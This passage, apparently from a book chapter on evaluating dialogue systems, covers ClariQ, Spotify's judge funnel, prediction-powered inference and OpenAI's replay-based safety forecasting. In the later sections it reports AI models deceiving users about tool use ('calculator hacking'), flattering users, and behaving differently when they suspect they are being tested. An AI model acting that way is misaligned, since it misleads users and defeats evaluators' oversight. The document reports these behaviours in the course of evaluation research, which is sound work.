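ClariQ (2020), a competition on clarifying questions in the same series as the 2018 small-talk competition, used offline scores as a filter. Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2021) explain in *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* how they built the dataset from 298 search topics. Annotators turned each topic into a request, such as "What is Fickle Creek Farm?", and rated from 1 to 4 how much it needed clarifying. Paid workers wrote possible clarifying questions. Other workers answered them as if they wanted something specific, such as the farm's products.

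In the first stage, each system chose clarifying questions from this bank of more than 3,000. A program added the chosen question and its stored answer to the request, ran a search with the combined text, and scored the top three documents using nDCG@3, which is 1 if they are the best possible documents in the best order. The design avoids the main fault of a replayed conversation because the dataset has an answer to whichever question the system picks, but only for one exchange and only for questions in the bank.

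Four teams went on to the second stage. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk received a request and the need behind it, read the conversation so far and answered the system's latest question. The organisers recalculated the document score from these conversations and published it for two of the four teams. The table gives each team's best first-stage results. Question relevance is the share of the relevant questions that appeared among a system's top 30 choices.

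| Team | Stage 1: documents (nDCG@3) | Stage 1: question relevance | Stage 2: documents (nDCG@3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl | 0.127 | 0.849 | – |
| NTES_ALONG | 0.123 | 0.874 | 0.055 |
| Soda | 0.120 | 0.843 | – |
| Baseline that never asks a question | 0.113 | – | – |
| TAL ML | 0.097 | 0.857 | 0.052 |

The offline ranking held for the only pair of systems that people compared. NTES_ALONG was ahead of TAL ML on both first-stage scores in the table and stayed ahead in the second stage, although TAL ML had been better at a third offline task, predicting how much a request needed clarifying. Annotators also read 120 pairs of conversations, one from each system, and preferred NTES_ALONG's in 56% to 59% of judgments on each of five qualities, including clarification and humanness. Aliannejadi and colleagues conclude that their automatic evaluation agrees with human judgments.

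The evidence for that conclusion is weak. With only two systems, a random guess would get the order right half the time. If each pair of conversations received one judgment, the 57% result has a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance could explain the preference. The results for the five qualities are also not independent, since the annotators judged all five on the same conversations. Karl, which led narrowly on documents in the offline evaluation, is missing from the final results, so it is unknown whether it would have kept its lead.

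The published paper can also mislead on this point because it uses the label "Roberta" for two teams' systems. Roberta is ahead of "ELECTRA" on documents in the first stage and behind it in the second. But Roberta's first-stage scores match Karl's on the ClariQ leaderboard, while *A Clarifying Question Selection System from NTES_ALONG in Convai3 Challenge* (Ou and Lin, 2020) lists the second-stage scores under TAL ML.

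A better reason to doubt that small offline differences predict results with people is that the ranking changed between the two offline sets, a development set and a hidden test set on different topics. One of Karl's entries had the highest document score on the development set but came 15th on the test set. The baseline that never asks a question scored below all 27 other entries on the development set, but below only six on the test set. The test set covered about 60 topics, too few to separate systems whose scores differ by a few thousandths.

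### New data from live sessions

Aliannejadi and colleagues also released, with the rest of the data, 499 three-turn conversations between people and the two systems, collected in the second stage. They had already generated about 1.6 million artificial conversations by joining stored questions and answers on the same topic. These are useful for training, but their answers do not take earlier turns into account. In the 499 real conversations, people do respond to earlier turns, but only to those of the two systems.

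Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, collected data continually. People asked their own questions, received answers from a system that picks out passages of text, and gave feedback on them. The team trained the system on the feedback and redeployed it for another round. Over thousands of interactions, the feedback improved the system. A dataset built this way reflects what users currently ask and the errors the current system makes.

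Researchers who train a system on data from online evaluation have to keep some of each round's data out of training. Otherwise the system learns to please the same users whose approval is then used to test it, as happened in part with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### The funnel at Spotify

Filtering is routine at companies that run many A/B tests. Spotify, where about 12% of A/B tests succeed, describes its approach as a funnel:

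1. Model judges score candidate versions for qualities such as relevance, coherence and tone, and the team drops the weak ones.
2. The survivors go into an A/B test, which shows whether users respond as the team predicted and whether anything else got worse.
3. The team runs the same judges on the output of both versions in the A/B test, and compares the judges' preference with what users did.
4. Where the two disagree, the team revises the judges.

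Spotify calls the offline step verification, which checks whether the output meets the standard its designers set. It calls the A/B test validation, which checks whether meeting that standard affects users as the designers expected. For example, a judge might confirm that an assistant has stopped making recommendations that do not suit the user, but only the A/B test can show whether people then keep using it.

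Unsuccessful tests can still be useful. The team learns something valid from about 64% of the company's tests, for example by ruling out an idea or catching a fault. But each test occupies users for weeks, so a higher success rate is worth having. Suppose a company has 1,000 ideas, of which 120 would help users, and its judge passes 80% of the good ideas and 40% of the others. The company then runs 448 tests instead of 1,000, and 96 of them succeed, which raises the success rate from 12% to 21%. However, the judge also rejects 24 good ideas.

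If the judge's scores were unrelated to users' reactions and it passed half of the ideas, the success rate would stay at 12% and 60 good ideas would be lost. The company would notice the unchanged rate but not the lost ideas, because the third step examines only versions that passed the filter. A/B testing a few randomly chosen rejects would reveal such losses. Spotify does not report how much its judges have raised the success rate.

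Filters can reject good candidates. Spotify reports that coding tests at the company Qodo showed no gain from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, although the model had improved substantially on longer tasks. The winner of the 2018 small-talk competition ranked only sixth on the automatic scores, so it would not have reached the human judges if the organisers had invited five teams instead of seven. A filter should therefore let more candidates through when their scores are close.

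### Testing one assumption at a time

In a funnel, the offline score is one hurdle. Raman and colleagues, who divided the gap in the British medical trial into steps, propose splitting the offline test into stages before a medical chatbot reaches patients. They would start with an ordinary benchmark, then test one at a time the assumptions that separate it from real use, measuring performance again each time.

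To bring the assumptions into the open, the benchmark's designers fill in a form called a BenchmarkCard. It asks who wrote the examples, whether they contain all the necessary information, whether they have one turn or several, whether the model's answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome the benchmark measures. A hospital or company then marks which answers hold in its own setting. For the scenarios in the British trial, four of the five fail and one holds in part. Different assumptions need different evidence:

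| Assumption | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Patients describe symptoms as doctors do | Collect messages from both and compare them |
| One message gives the same result as a conversation | Run both and compare performance |
| People adopt what the model recommends | Run an experiment in which people make the decision |
| The measured outcome reflects patients' health | Use existing research on the link, or run a new randomised trial |

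The table lists the tests from least to most expensive, so a developer who finds a serious problem early can fix the system before paying for the later tests. In the British trial, the first two tests alone would have revealed about half of the gap.

The first two tests in Raman and colleagues' procedure check for a statistical difference between benchmark conversations and real ones, but a small sample may show no difference merely because it is small. They accept that passing such a test is not enough, and that someone who knows the field has to decide what to compare. They also developed the method on a trial that had already finished, so it is not yet known how many failures it would catch in advance.

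### Correcting a model judge with a few user ratings

People's judgments can also correct an offline score numerically. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap automatic grades with a few human ones. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) presents it as a way round the cost of having people rate the long outputs of language models. A company could apply it to user satisfaction as follows:

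1. A model judge grades a large number $N$ of conversations as satisfactory (1) or not (0).
2. For a random sample of $m$ conversations, the company also obtains the user's own verdict.
3. On this sample, it calculates how far the judge's average is above or below the users' average.
4. It subtracts that difference from the judge's average over all $N$ conversations.

Writing $\hat Y$ for the judge's verdict and $Y$ for the user's, the estimated share of satisfied users is

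$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat Y_j - Y_j\big)$$

The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. Its precision does depend on the judge. Let $a$ be the share of all conversations that the judge wrongly passes, $b$ the share that it wrongly fails, and $p$ the share that it passes overall. The variance that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives can then take the form

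$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{a + b - (a-b)^2}{m}$$

Suppose a judge has graded 10,000 conversations, 400 users have also given their verdict, and 62% of users are satisfied. The table gives a worked example for each of two judges.

| | Weaker judge | Better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly passes ($a$) | 22% | 10% |
| Wrongly fails ($b$) | 4% | 2% |
| Judge's average ($p$) | 80% | 70% |
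| Correction from the 400 ratings | −18 points | −8 points |
| Corrected estimate | 62% | 62% |
| Standard error of the corrected estimate | 2.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Standard error using the 400 ratings alone | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |

For the better judge, the variance is $0.70 \times 0.30 / 10{,}000$ plus $(0.12 - 0.0064)/400$, or about 0.000305, so the standard error is 1.7 points. With this judge, the 400 ratings are as informative as about 770 ratings alone. The weaker judge adds nothing, although it agrees with users 74% of the time, because the correction comes from only 400 conversations and so many disagreements make it as noisy as the ratings.

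Judging more conversations would not help. Even a million would only lower the better judge's standard error from 1.75 to 1.69 points, because nearly all the uncertainty lies in the correction. A company with more money to spend should improve the judge or collect more ratings. It can also get a little more out of a poor judge by trusting it less:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_m + \lambda\,\big(\bar{\hat Y}_N - \bar{\hat Y}_m\big)$$

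Here $\bar Y_m$ is the users' average on the sample, and the bracket is the difference between the judge's average on all conversations and on the sample. A weight $\lambda$ of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The best weight for the weaker judge is about 0.5, which reduces the standard error to 2.2 points.

The correction matters most in comparisons, because a judge can be biased towards one system. Suppose two versions of an assistant each satisfy 62% of users, but the judge makes the weaker judge's errors on version A and the better judge's errors on version B, perhaps because A's replies are longer. Without correction, A would score 80% and B 70%. With 10,000 conversations for each version, this false lead is about 16 times its standard error. With 400 user verdicts per version, the corrected difference averages zero, with a standard error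 of about 3 points. The company would need a separate sample for each version, since the judge's errors on one are a poor guide to its errors on the other.

The method removes the judge's bias but not any bias in the users' verdicts. If a company replaced the random sample with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people volunteer, the method would shift the judge's estimate towards the wrong value.

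Published gains are modest. On one group of tasks, *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* reports that earlier versions of the method narrowed the confidence interval to 93% of its usual width, or 91% with some adjustment of the judge, while its own version narrowed it to 85%. The paper equates this with needing 60% fewer human ratings, but the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 85% corresponds to about 28% fewer.

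*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to rankings, correcting a strong model's verdicts on pairs of answers with a much smaller set of human verdicts. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), rankings made with correct labels for 5% of the items had correlations of 0.77 and 0.79 with the true order on two tests. The lower ends of the margins of error were 0.45 and 0.49, so this many labels can separate strong models from weak ones but not models close together in the ranking.

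### Replaying product conversations before a release

Offline and online evidence can also meet in a forecast, which a company makes before a release and checks afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI for models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The method has five steps:

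1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a model judge count how often each known kind occurs. The rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, measure the same rates in real conversations, with the same judge.

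This method replays existing conversation histories, as in the offline tests described earlier, but the conversations are recent and come from the product's own users. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcome, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

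When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was correct in 7 of the 13. Across all tracked categories, the replay's accuracy was 84%. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

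The correlation probably makes the method look better than it is, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Predicting no change from the previous model was a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer to the actual rate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average, so the data did not support the team's first hypothesis. Many rates had hardly changed since GPT-5.2, which favours the baseline. The replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

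The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same model. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the test environment and the product, such as in how tools behaved. Engineers can reduce errors of this kind. Changes in what users asked accounted for errors of about 2.5 times at most.

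Replayed conversations are also harder to recognise as tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of the items from each traditional test. This is a strong argument for using real conversations as test material, since some models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and services that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. The team had another model imitate the tools' responses for coding agents used by OpenAI's staff. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, and records of earlier tool calls, its imitations passed for real in 49.5% of comparisons, close to the 50%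 expected if the detector were guessing. Without that access, they passed in 11.6%.

The replay stops after one reply, so it does not capture how users react to the new model. Evaluators can use it to count flattering replies if they think to look for them, but not to learn whether users come to rely on the flattery. In early experiments, the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attachments, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Like a small A/B test, a replay can also miss rare disasters.

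Outside evaluators generally have no access to such conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. That is accurate enough for outsiders to roughly check a company's figures. However, the test covered only OpenAI's models, and the WildChat conversations were with earlier ones.

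### When one protocol is enough

Combining protocols takes time, and Spotify advises against demanding the same evidence for every change. Offline evaluation is enough when the outcome is entirely in the text and a program can check it. For example, if an assistant has to convert a question into a database query, developers can run the query to see whether it works. Raman and colleagues contrast medicine with coding, where developers can test the product in isolation. Offline evidence can also be enough to reject a version. If a new medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5 of 100 written emergency cases, its developers don't need a trial to decide against releasing it. A researcher comparing two training methods on QuAC also needs only offline evaluation, provided the claim is about QuAC.

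Live evaluation is enough for small, harmless and reversible changes in a product with many users. For example, a company can run an A/B test right away to find out whether people prefer shorter greetings. An offline score would add little because no dataset contains the answer. Similarly, a company with 400 good user ratings and a judge like the weaker one above may as well report the ratings alone.

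Neither offline nor online evaluation is enough on its own when a mistake could hurt people and the benefit depends on what they do with the answer. A hospital considering a chatbot for patients needs offline tests first, because it can't ethically discover dangerous replies by giving them to patients. It then needs to test the chatbot with patients, because a model that does well on its own may not help the people who use it, as the British trial showed.
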